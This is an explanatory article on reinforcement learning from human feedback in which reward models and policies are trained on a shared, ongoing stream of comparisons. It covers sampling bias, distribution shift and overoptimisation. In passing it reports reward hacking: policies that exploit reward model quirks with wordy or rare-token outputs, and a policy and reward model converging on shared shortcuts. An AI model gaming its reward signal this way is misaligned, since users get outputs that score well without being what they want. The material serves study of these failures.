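# When reward learning and data collection share one stream of human feedback

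## What does it mean to learn a reward and collect data from the same feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards behaviour that people prefer when nobody can write that preference as a formula. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, a statistical model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that the model scores highly. Its best-known use is on large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The feedback usually consists of comparisons because they are easy to collect. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

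In the textbook version, developers collect the comparisons, fit the model and train the system, once and in that order. Developers of large chatbots often collect more comparisons after training, and people then compare answers from the newly trained system. The human judgements now form a feedback stream, a sequence collected while the system is still learning. This arrangement is called coupled learning, because the learner's current state, shaped by earlier judgements, helps determine which feedback comes next.

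### Once round the cycle

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The chatbot's policy, the rule by which it writes responses, is a neural network that gives every possible response a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two draws usually differ. Response A recommends cold water and blotting, in three lines. Response B covers the same ground in a page and adds a warning about silk. The person picks A. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its data this way. At each turn of a conversation, crowdworkers saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and carried on the conversation from there.

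The choice goes into a dataset, and the dataset trains a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Nobody observes rewards, only choices, so the fitting needs an assumption that ties the two together. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another a logistic function of their difference in reward:

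P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and no gap gives 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, which is why comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, not its absolute level. Refitting adjusts the network to raise the predicted probability of the choices people made. Surprising choices have a larger effect. In the first example, the push on the gap between the two scores is 0.27 if the person picks A, as expected, and 0.73 if they pick B.

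The formula treats disagreement between people as noise around one underlying reward, which is a large simplification. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Lambert and Calandra (2023) reported in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models of that period often peaked at 60–75% accuracy on unseen comparisons.

A reward model of modest accuracy can still be useful if it is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Among all pairs where it gives one response a 73% chance of being preferred, people should choose that response 73% of the time. In the Anthropic study, reward models fitted only to helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those fitted to a mixture of helpfulness and harmfulness comparisons were slightly underconfident. But the check used the same kind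 of comparisons as the training data, and calibration worsened towards higher scores, which is where further training takes the policy.

Now the policy trains. It writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. No person takes part in this step, so nothing in it distinguishes a high score that reflects quality from one that reflects a mistake in the reward model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting policy:

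total reward = r − λ × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one policy's output distribution is from another's. It is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. If the new policy writes only responses that made up a tenth of the old policy's output, in the same proportions as before, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The penalty subtracted from the reward is λ times the divergence. Bai and colleagues used a λ of 0.001, and their divergences were typically under 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a reward unit. A tenth of a unit is the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison, and Bai and colleagues said the penalty might have been unnecessary.

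Then the new policy writes two responses to the next person's question, and the cycle starts again.

Running this cycle with people is expensive for experiments, because every change to the policy requires new human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human judges. Much of the later evidence depends on this substitute. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to fit and test smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Because a gold reward model can score any response at any time, an experimenter can compare the learned score with the "true" score throughout training and see overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true score stalls or falls. However, a gold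 reward model cannot reproduce a judge who tires or changes her mind, because its standards stay fixed however the policy behaves.

### Two jobs and three links

The vote for response A changed the learner's estimate of which answers are good, and that change affected what the learner tries next. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, similarly say that new preference data should refine both the reward model and the policy.

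Some learners keep a probability distribution over possible rewards rather than a single best guess. The distribution they hold before counting the next feedback is called a prior, and they use it for exploration, which means trying behaviour other than the current best guess in order to learn about it. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), approximates such a distribution with a hundred small networks attached to one language model, each giving its own estimate of the reward. Every new choice a judge makes adjusts all hundred networks, and their remaining disagreement determines which comparison a judge sees next.

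Learning a reward and collecting data can interfere with each other. If the early votes happen to undervalue concise answers, the policy may soon stop writing them, and then no later vote can correct the reward model's error about them.

Reward learning and data collection are coupled through three links, and a system can have one of them without the others. The most basic link is that the policy determines which behaviour people judge. Anthropic's crowdworkers could compare only the responses that its deployed models had produced, and training tends to narrow the range of a policy's responses. The company therefore deployed several snapshots of the policy at once to keep some variety in the data. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls ordinary sampling passive because its only source of variety is the randomness already in the policy.

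A reward model can also determine which items reach the judges. For 52,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, a reward model fitted to earlier comparisons ranked candidate responses, most often 16 at a time, and crowdworkers saw the top of the ranking. Asghari and colleagues also drew 16 responses per prompt, but used a different acquisition rule, the rule for picking which items people are to judge. From the 120 possible pairs, it chose the one for which the hundred networks' predictions of the winner varied most. In a simpler system they built for comparison, two of the 16 responses went to the judge at random. The policy still shaped the data in that system, but the reward model did not directly affect the selection.

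Finally, the agent's behaviour may change people's judgements, so that they would later judge the same pair of responses differently. Bai and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when the gaps between some of their models were smaller than in earlier work. They mainly suspected a change in how they sampled responses, but they also wondered, without testing it, whether the crowdworkers' expectations had shifted after talking mostly to better models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this possibility mathematically. Outputs and preferences both update, and an equilibrium is a pair of the two that neither update changes.

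It pays to keep these links apart because they call for different remedies. When the policy or the reward model selects what people judge, the verdicts may be perfectly sound, but they are an unrepresentative sample. That is a statistical problem, and other data, or a correction for how the data arose, can in principle repair it. When behaviour moves the verdicts, an agent may gain by changing the feedback, and the problem becomes one of incentives. A representative sample of altered verdicts would still mislead.

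### One round, repeated rounds and continuous learning

How strongly reward learning and data collection affect each other depends on how often the learner asks for new feedback. Asghari and colleagues compared several feedback schedules on the same 200,000 prompts, using a gold reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge.

In a single round, the starting policy writes every pair of responses, and the developers fit one reward model and train the policy against it. Nothing learned in training affects the data, so reward learning and data collection are not coupled. With repeated rounds, the developers collect a new batch of comparisons after each training run. They used batches of 25,600 choices, and after each one they reset the reward model and the policy to their initial weights and trained both on all the data gathered so far. Under continuous learning, both networks took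 a small step after every 64 choices. Over the whole set of prompts, the data comes from one version of the policy in a single round, about eight with repeated rounds, and more than three thousand under continuous learning.

Earlier algorithms that learned continuously improved for a while and then collapsed. The DeepMind team avoided this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. Its strongest version, which updated continuously and selected informative pairs, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the single round achieved with 200,000. Those choices came from a simulated judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, though, and the gain might well be smaller with real people.

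The word "online" covers both coupled schedules. Anthropic used it for repeated rounds, training new models on an enlarged dataset roughly once a week. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "iterative" for updates after large batches and contrasts these with updating the policy after every pair.

Repeated rounds also suit the way developers buy data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes vendors who deliver comparisons in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a typical contract. A round can also coincide with a product release. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta took its social chat characters through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, and that after launch, users' conversations with the deployed model went into the training data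 for later versions.

Developers accept the coupling because a single round of feedback leaves them with a reward model fitted to a policy they no longer use. The first dataset contains only the starting policy's responses. Once training has changed the policy, the reward model must score text unlike its training data, a case of distribution shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that, unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited data from the starting policy may leave it with the wrong fit for the current one. The mismatch is worst for good responses, where it also does the most harm. As *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, the starting policy's responses mostly earn low rewards, so the reward model has few good ones to learn from.

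The best early evidence that fresh data help with real judges comes from a controlled experiment by Bai and colleagues. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from their earliest models. They trained another on a dataset of the same size, split equally among comparisons from those models, comparisons of responses that a reward model had ranked, and comparisons from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and because the datasets were the same size, the gain did not come from having more data. It could have come from the newer policies or the reward model's ranking, but the second dataset contained both, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

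Fresh comparisons are harder to learn from because both responses in a pair now tend to be good. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of choices correctly on comparisons from the earliest models and 67% on those from the weekly rounds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a gold reward model and found that for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and that a little overoptimisation remained in every design they tried. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), adds that when the reward model follows the policy closely, without human judgements from outside the loop, the two can converge on shared shortcuts instead of the intended goal.

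## When does it matter that the learner chose its own data?

Coupled learning produces a dataset shaped by the learner's own earlier guesses. Clinical trials that move patients towards the more promising treatment produce the same kind of data, as do retailers that show visitors whichever web page has sold more so far. A learner with a correct model of how people judge, a correct prior and a complete record can update its beliefs exactly as if somebody else had picked the questions. The data can mislead a learner that lacks any of these, or one that keeps a single best guess instead of a distribution, as the usual reward model does.

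### Why the learner's choices cancel

The learner's choice of data is harmless under conditions that come from work on missing data. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives two conditions under which a Bayesian analyst can ignore the process that left gaps in a dataset. In a feedback stream, the gaps are the judgements that the learner never requested. First, the data must be missing at random, meaning that, given what the record shows, the probability of this pattern of gaps does not depend on what the missing values would have been. Second, whatever governs the gaps must be distinct from what the analyst wants to learn, so that before seeing the data, knowing about one would tell her nothing about the other. When both conditions hold, statisticians call the process ignorable.

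The phrase "missing at random" is slightly misleading, because the condition does not require randomness. A learner that always requests feedback on the option it currently rates highest satisfies the condition, since the data it has already recorded are all that determine its next query.

The reason is a cancellation. Write θ for the true reward, a for the item that the learner picks at each step t, and y for the verdict. The probability of the whole record is a product of choice terms and verdict terms:

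P(record | θ) = [product of P(a_t | record so far)] × [product of P(y_t | a_t, θ)]

The choice terms do not contain θ, because the learner does not know θ and can act only on its record, perhaps with some coin flips. Bayes' rule multiplies this expression by the prior and divides by the sum of the same thing over every possible reward. The choice terms are then a common factor above and below the line, and they drop out:

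P(θ | record) = prior(θ) × V(θ) / Σ prior(θ′) × V(θ′)

Here V(θ) is the product of the verdict terms alone. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) give the general proof in a few lines in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*. The same fact is a standard lemma about bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that any two algorithms that could have produced a given history lead to the same posterior. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses the cancellation to prove that the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable two hypotheses make the record, is the same whichever algorithm gathered the data.

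The learner's posterior will depend on the votes, but before it asks anything, the average of all the posteriors it might reach, weighted by how probable it thinks each record is, equals its prior. This is because the probability of a record h times the posterior given h is the joint probability of θ and h, and adding that up over all records gives the probability of θ. Choosing questions differently changes which records are likely and how far each one moves the learner's beliefs, but not this average. Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026), in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, describe this as a constraint that every experiment must obey, including one that stops as soon as the results look good. So a learner with a sound model cannot pick questions that it expects will raise its estimate of an option on average.

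Both results assume that a verdict depends only on the item and the true reward. If earlier behaviour has changed the judge, the verdict terms are wrong unless the learner's model includes the change.

### A good option dropped after one vote

For example, a learner might have two options, A and B. People approve of A 50% of the time, which the learner knows, and of B 60% of the time, which it has to find out. It tries B once. If the person disapproves, the learner drops B for good. If the person approves, it tries B nine more times.

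In 40% of runs the learner drops B, and B's recorded approval is 0. In the other 60%, the record holds one certain approval and an average of 5.4 from the next nine tries, so approval averages 0.64. Over all runs the average is

0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.384

On this measure B looks clearly worse than A, although it is better and every vote was honest.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this holds generally under two assumptions. The first is that a learner that picks an option would still pick it if its average were higher and all else were equal. The second is that when the learner passes over an option, that option's past results do not affect which of the others it picks. Each option's recorded average is then, in expectation, no higher than its true average, and it is lower whenever the option's results affect how often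 the learner tries it. This happens because an option with a lucky start gets more tries, which bring its average back down towards the truth, while an option with an unlucky start gets few further tries to correct its low average.

The bias appears within three votes. In their smallest example, a learner tries two options once each and gives the third try to whichever did better, with ties going to the first. If people approve of the options at rates p and q, the biases in the estimated rates are −½p(1−p)q and −½q(1−q)(1−p). For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the biases are −0.075 and −0.06.

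Collecting more data may not remove the bias. Nie and colleagues simulated a greedy learner, which always picks the option with the best average so far, on two options worth 1 and 0.75 with noise of standard deviation 1. The bias was −0.29 after 8 rounds and still about −0.2 after 1,000, because a greedy learner can abandon an option early and never return to it. When the learner picked at random a tenth of the time, the bias nearly disappeared in long runs.

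Deliberate exploration reduces the bias, but slowly. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, analysed UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the score of options it has tried less often. They measured the bias in standard errors, the usual unit of sampling uncertainty. For any option that is not the single best, the bias falls in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million removes only about 30% of it. The bias distorts confidence intervals most when several options tie for best, which could easily happen with two equally good ways of answering a question. A larger bonus reduces the bias, but makes the algorithm try worse options more often.

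The individual votes are not distorted. Across thousands of pooled runs of the A and B example, B averages 3.84 approvals in 6.4 tries per run, which is exactly 0.6. The figure of 0.384 comes from giving a run with one vote the same weight as a run with ten. But pooling does little for a learner that has only one run and has already dropped B.

The bias can also be upward. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) traces its direction to how the learner samples, when it stops and which option the analyst then reports. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that common algorithms underestimate every option when the number of rounds is fixed beforehand. But a learner that keeps trying B until the first approval and then stops would record an average approval of about 0.77, which is too high. An analyst who looks only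 at the runs in which the learner kept B would also get too high a figure, 0.64. Nie and colleagues connect this last effect with the winner's curse, the tendency of whatever looks best in a sample to look better than it is. A policy trained on a reward model is trained towards high scores, so the winner's curse can leave the responses it favours overrated while those it has abandoned remain underrated.

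### A calibrated belief can still be wrong about B

A learner with a uniform prior starts by treating every approval rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for B. After s approvals and f disapprovals, its posterior is Beta(s+1, f+1), which has mean (s+1)/(s+f+2). After one disapproval, its estimate of B is therefore 1/3, well below the true rate of 0.6.

The posterior mean is still calibrated. Across many such problems, with B's true rate spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first vote goes against B in half of them. The true rates in that half average exactly 1/3, whether the learner then drops B, tries it nine more times or decides by tossing a coin. In the other half the true rates average 2/3, so the overall mean is 1/2, matching the prior. The raw averages are not calibrated, because their mean across the same problems is 0.35, well below the true mean of 0.5.

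So the learner's inference is sound, but its decision may be poor. After one disapproval, its posterior probability that B beats A is still 25%. One in four of the options it drops is better than A, and it will never learn which, because it collects no more votes on them.

Calibration also holds only on average over the problems that the prior describes, which is a weaker guarantee than many people expect from statistics. If B's true rate is 0.6 in every run, the learner's final estimate averages only about 0.50. With ten votes in every run, the average would have been 0.58. Rubin made the same distinction in 1976, noting that inferences about how an estimate behaves over repeated samples need a further condition, that the observed data be "observed at random".

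Even with a large dataset, an interval can meet one standard and fail the other. Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, give the example of a learner that assigns two equally good options in batches by Thompson sampling, picking each option with the probability that it is the better one. Even in the limit of infinite data, its 95% credible intervals can contain the true value less than 95% of the time. Averaged over the prior, they still contain it 95% of the time.

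### Where the conditions fail

Seaman and colleagues stress that ignorability, as Rubin used the term, is a property of the assumed model, whether or not that model is correct. It means that modelling the selection as well would not change the answer, even if that answer is wrong.

The learner may drop B because its prior is wrong. Suppose the true rates of options like B follow Beta(7,5), which has a mean of 0.58 and puts only about 2% of its weight below 0.3. The right estimate for B after one disapproval is then 7/13, or 0.54, which still beats A. A learner with a uniform prior drops B because that prior puts too much weight on very bad options.

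With data from a fixed sampling scheme, a wrong prior matters less as votes accumulate. Du and colleagues extended that result to adaptive data, provided that the number of tries grows without limit for every option. Even then, the prior's influence may shrink very slowly. Under efficient bandit algorithms, the number of times an inferior option is tried grows only with the logarithm of the total, so a dataset of a million votes may hold very few about that option. Once the learner drops an option, the prior's influence on the estimate for that option stops shrinking.

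A reward model that cannot represent the true reward fails in another way. The choice terms still cancel, but the true reward is not among the candidates. The posterior settles on whichever candidate best predicts the collected votes, which depend on the learner's choices. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to a page and shorter ones beyond that, but the model can represent only a linear effect of length. A policy that writes short answers will collect votes favoring longer ones, while a policy that writes long answers will collect votes favoring shorter ones. Even the best fit to one set of votes will be wrong for the other.

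Most reward models also drop the distribution that the Bayesian argument relies on. As Liu and colleagues explain, the standard method picks the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. The choice terms cancel from this calculation too, so the learner gets the same estimate that independent data would have given. But the estimate doesn't show how much evidence supports it. After one disapproval, the estimated approval rate for B is 0, just as it would be after a thousand straight disapprovals. A learner that acts on this estimate alone can't distinguish an option that people dislike from one it has hardly tried, so it has no reason to try B again.

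Missing votes cause a different problem. Suppose 60% of people approve of B and all of them vote, but only half of those who disapprove do. Of every ten people, six vote to approve and two vote to disapprove, so the record shows 75% approval. More votes only make the learner more certain of 75%. This violates Rubin's condition, because whether a vote is missing depends on what the vote would have been.

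Selection before the vote can have the same effect. When Anthropic's reward model ranked candidate responses for its crowdworkers, the ranking depended on earlier comparisons and on the text of the responses. If the developers keep all of that on file, the selection is ignorable for a learner with the right model. It is not ignorable if an engineer reads the candidates and quietly removes those she thinks are bad, because her opinion carries information about the true reward that is not in the record. The choice terms then contain θ and no longer cancel. The bandit textbook notes a similar limit to its lemma, which is that the algorithm can matter again when the analyst sees only some of the rounds, or knows only that the history belongs to some larger set.

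The distinction also applies to questionable research practices. A scientist who collects data until a result becomes statistically significant has run an adaptive experiment. Adusumilli and colleagues show that a Bayesian analysis can account for this if she discloses all the relevant data. If she hides some results, their guarantee no longer applies.

### The same ten votes, counted twice

Even with a good model and a full record, a learner can go wrong by using the same feedback twice. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior and collects ten votes on a new option, six of them approving. Its posterior is Beta(7,5), with a standard deviation of 0.137. If the developer then uses the same ten votes to set a more informative prior, the learner starts from Beta(7,5), adds the six approvals and four disapprovals again, and arrives at Beta(13,9). The standard deviation falls to 0.103 without any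 new votes.

The mistake affects what the learner does next. Suppose it has a rival option that it knows is worth 0.7. Under Thompson sampling, it tries the new option whenever a random draw from that option's posterior exceeds 0.7, which happens about 21% of the time under Beta(7,5) and about 15% under Beta(13,9). The learner therefore explores less without any new evidence, and it collects fewer votes that could correct its estimate. If the mistake repeats until each vote has counted ten times, the chance of trying the new option falls below 2%.

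Ordinary learning from round to round avoids this flaw, because yesterday's posterior can serve as today's prior as long as today's votes are new. The mistake is easier to make with neural networks, because a network's starting weights act as a loose kind of prior. If a team starts each round with last round's reward model and retrains it on the entire dataset, it may in effect count the old comparisons again. Resetting the weights before each round, as Asghari and colleagues did in their repeated-rounds schedule, removes that risk.

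A less obvious way to double count is through the prior. In the A and B example, a single vote on B can only be a disapproval, so the number of votes is itself evidence. Suppose a developer notices that options with one vote tend to be poor and gives them a low prior. Across the imagined problems with evenly spread rates, that prior is Beta(1,2), which already includes the disapproval. Counting the vote again gives Beta(1,3) and an estimate of 1/4, when the right answer is 1/3. Adusumilli and colleagues find the same error when analysts apply CLOSE, a recent statistical method, to adaptive experiments. CLOSE lets the prior depend on the precision of each estimate, and hence on the sample size. This is valid if the experimenter fixes the sample sizes in advance, but under adaptive sampling they depend on the results.

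A learner can still get its prior from data, an approach called empirical Bayes, which is justified when there are many related tasks. If the records of many earlier options show true approval rates spread like Beta(7,5), then ten new votes with six approvals give Beta(13,9), and the smaller standard deviation is correct. The two learners hold the same posterior, but only the one whose prior came from other options has evidence beyond its own ten votes.

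Adusumilli and colleagues show that a prior can be estimated from many tasks even when the learner chose its own data in each one. Their method picks the prior that makes the combined results of all the tasks most probable, and it does not require knowing how the samples were selected. If the form of the prior is left open, the fitted prior equals the average of the posteriors it produces, which is the finite-sample version of the rule that the expected posterior equals the prior. A rival approach based on the distribution of the raw averages fails because adaptive sampling distorts that distribution. They applied their method to 61 experiments by the fashion retailer ASOS, whose rules for stopping an experiment are secret.

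Each task's data still enter twice, once in the prior and once in the update, but when there are many tasks, each has little influence on the prior. With a single task, the method would fail. If six of ten votes were approvals, the prior that makes this result most probable would put all its weight on an approval rate of 0.6, and no later vote could change the estimate. The analyst can remove the overlap by fitting each task's prior to the other tasks' data only. Adusumilli and colleagues prove that, for independent experiments and a bell-shaped prior, this version performs nearly as well as an analyst who knows the true prior. Its extra error relative to that analyst is a fraction of the raw averages' extra error, and that fraction shrinks in proportion to one over the number of tasks.

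The defence holds only to the extent that the tasks are comparable. Adusumilli and colleagues would pool experiments from one business unit of a retailer, but not advertising trials with drug discovery. The same problem can arise within a single chatbot, because a prior fitted to how people judge its recipes may poorly predict how they judge its medical advice.

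## Why does a reward model become wrong about the policy trained on it?

A reward model can be badly wrong about the policy trained on it, even if every human judgement was honest and the model fit those judgements well. One reason is that the new policy produces responses unlike those that people judged. Another is that training favours whatever the reward model overrates, which would cause errors even if the new responses resembled the judged ones.

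### The best fit depends on which policy wrote the responses

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in one, two or three paragraphs. People like two paragraphs best, and the true rewards for the three lengths are 0, 1 and 0. As in the earlier example, the reward model can represent only a linear effect of length, so it scores each answer as a slope θ times its number of paragraphs.

The first policy writes one or two paragraphs, equally often. When two answers differ in length, people pick the longer one 73% of the time, and a reward model with a slope of 1 per paragraph predicts this exactly. Training on that reward model favors length, so the next policy writes two or three paragraphs. People now pick the shorter answer 73% of the time, which fits a slope of −1, but the reward model still predicts that they will pick the longer one 73% of the time.

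Ackermann and colleagues derive the general version. Fitting a reward model means minimising its loss, which is the average of −log(probability that the model gave to the choice people made). Let θ° be the parameters with the lowest loss on pairs from the first policy, and θ* those with the lowest loss on pairs from a later policy. Since θ* is the best possible fit to the later policy by definition,

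loss on later policy(θ°) ≥ loss on later policy(θ*)

For the pairs in the example that differ in length, the left side is 1.04 and the right side is 0.58. Assigning every answer a 50% chance would give a loss of 0.69, so the old reward model does worse than guessing.

More data from the first policy brings the fitted parameters closer to θ°, which is the wrong target. If the first policy had written three paragraphs 1% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two lengths, the best slope with unlimited comparisons would be about 0.9, and training would still lengthen the answers. A reward model with a separate score for each length would learn all three rewards, given enough of the rare pairs. The same parameters would then be best for both policies, and the two sides of the inequality would be equal. The part of the gap that unlimited data cannot close therefore comes from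 misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters matches the truth. With limited data, a flexible model can also be wrong about three-paragraph answers because the data contain few of them.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models for language are generally misspecified. The error passes to the policy because every training update relies on the reward model's scores. They conclude that even unlimited training may not lead to the best policy.

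However, they measure "best" by the reward model with parameters θ*, which is itself a good approximation only for one policy's output. In the example, a slope of −1 is correct between two and three paragraphs, but a policy trained on it would go back to single paragraphs, which people like no better than three.

The same team showed this decay in a toy experiment. Each "response" was a pair of numbers, the true reward was a bumpy surface, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs accurately near the first policy. As the policy moved away, the model's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose for a while and then dropped. To correct for this, the team reweights the old comparisons to resemble the new policy's output.

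### Training favours overrated responses

Suppose a reward model is right on average about every kind of response. Its score for each response is the true reward plus a random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. If a developer draws 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is on average 1.77 standard deviations, or 2.5, above the mean. The response's true reward averages only 1.25 above the mean, because the other half of the apparent gain is error.

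Gao and colleagues give the rule behind this calculation. When the errors average zero, the expected true reward of a response with a given score is

mean + (score − mean) × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

This is the winner's curse again, applied to responses within one policy's output. The reward model overestimates the responses it selects, but this does not make optimisation harmful, because under these assumptions a higher score still means a higher expected true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore reasoned that selection on noise could not explain experiments in which the true score fell. They expected distribution shift to be the main cause.

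The two effects make each other worse. A reward model applied to unfamiliar responses will overrate some and underrate others, and training moves the policy towards the overrated ones. So even if the errors balance out across all possible responses, they skew towards overrating on the responses the trained policy writes.

Lambert's textbook distinguishes this overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimised policy gets high scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what users want. The textbook's examples include wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful, and strings of rare tokens that raise the score through a quirk of the reward model.

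### What happened with one round of feedback

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, using comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They usually collected comparisons throughout training. To find out whether this mattered, they also trained agents on comparisons collected only at the beginning. For these tests, they computed each choice between clips from the true score instead of asking people, using 5,500 comparisons per run for Atari and 700 for the robots.

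The agents given only early feedback did poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, probably because a beginner at Pong loses many more points than it wins, which left few examples of winning in the early clips. Labeling mistakes cannot explain the failure, since the labels came directly from the true score. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback while the agent learns.

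Five years later, Bai and colleagues found signs of the same problem in chatbots trained on human choices. Their reward models became less accurate as the scores of both responses in a pair rose. The researchers gave three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the dataset contained few good responses, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. New data from a better policy mainly addresses the shortage of good examples.

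Bai and colleagues also looked for overoptimisation without collecting new judgements. They split their comparisons into halves, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained policies on one model while checking them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training and then diverged, with the second model giving lower scores. Because both halves came from the same source, the gap reveals only errors peculiar to the first model, which training had selected for. They did not treat the test as conclusive because it misses errors that both models share.

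A reward model can also score one quality of a policy reliably but not another. In one run, the policy's helpfulness scores stayed within the normal range of the comparison data, while its harmlessness scores reached the upper tail. The team judged that it had overoptimised harmlessness and that helpfulness could probably still improve.

Anthropic's reward models could make serious errors on unfamiliar text. In the worst case the researchers found, one answer to a question about American presidential elections admitted ignorance and the other gave a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. The models scored the fluent answer much higher. The researchers had written that answer by hand, but the models had been trained only on responses written by language models.

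Gao and colleagues turned overoptimisation into curves that could be measured. They used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, as the distance travelled, and set the starting policy's true score to zero. They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The true scores followed

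best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

α is the early gain per unit of distance, and β is how quickly that gain wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

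Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less, since a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given divergence, though the team warned that this might depend on their training settings.

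Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results of these algorithms, with GPT-4 judging quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for overoptimisation is stronger than the evidence for that formula.

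A natural response is to collect much more data from the starting policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this can help. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among responses, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms inside the brackets sets the limit. Allowing more divergence helps only until K reaches roughly log(pM), and beyond that the developer risks overoptimisation.

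They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of Gao and colleagues' gold model, and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain grew roughly with √log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but with either fit the returns diminish quickly.

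The theory assumes that whoever chose the pairs had no information about the rewards, so it does not cover coupled learning. The experiments used one fixed policy and selected or reweighted its responses instead of training it further, so they do not show how much a developer could gain by collecting the same number of labels on responses from newer policies.

### Four rounds of fresh labels

Gao and colleagues made a prediction about this. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal steps, and the developers collect new comparisons and fit a new reward model before each step. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final true score under reinforcement learning is

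d × (α − β log d + β log k)

Using k rounds instead of one increases the gain by βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so each further round adds less. Retraining also leaves α unchanged, so on their interpretation it does not reduce selection on noise.

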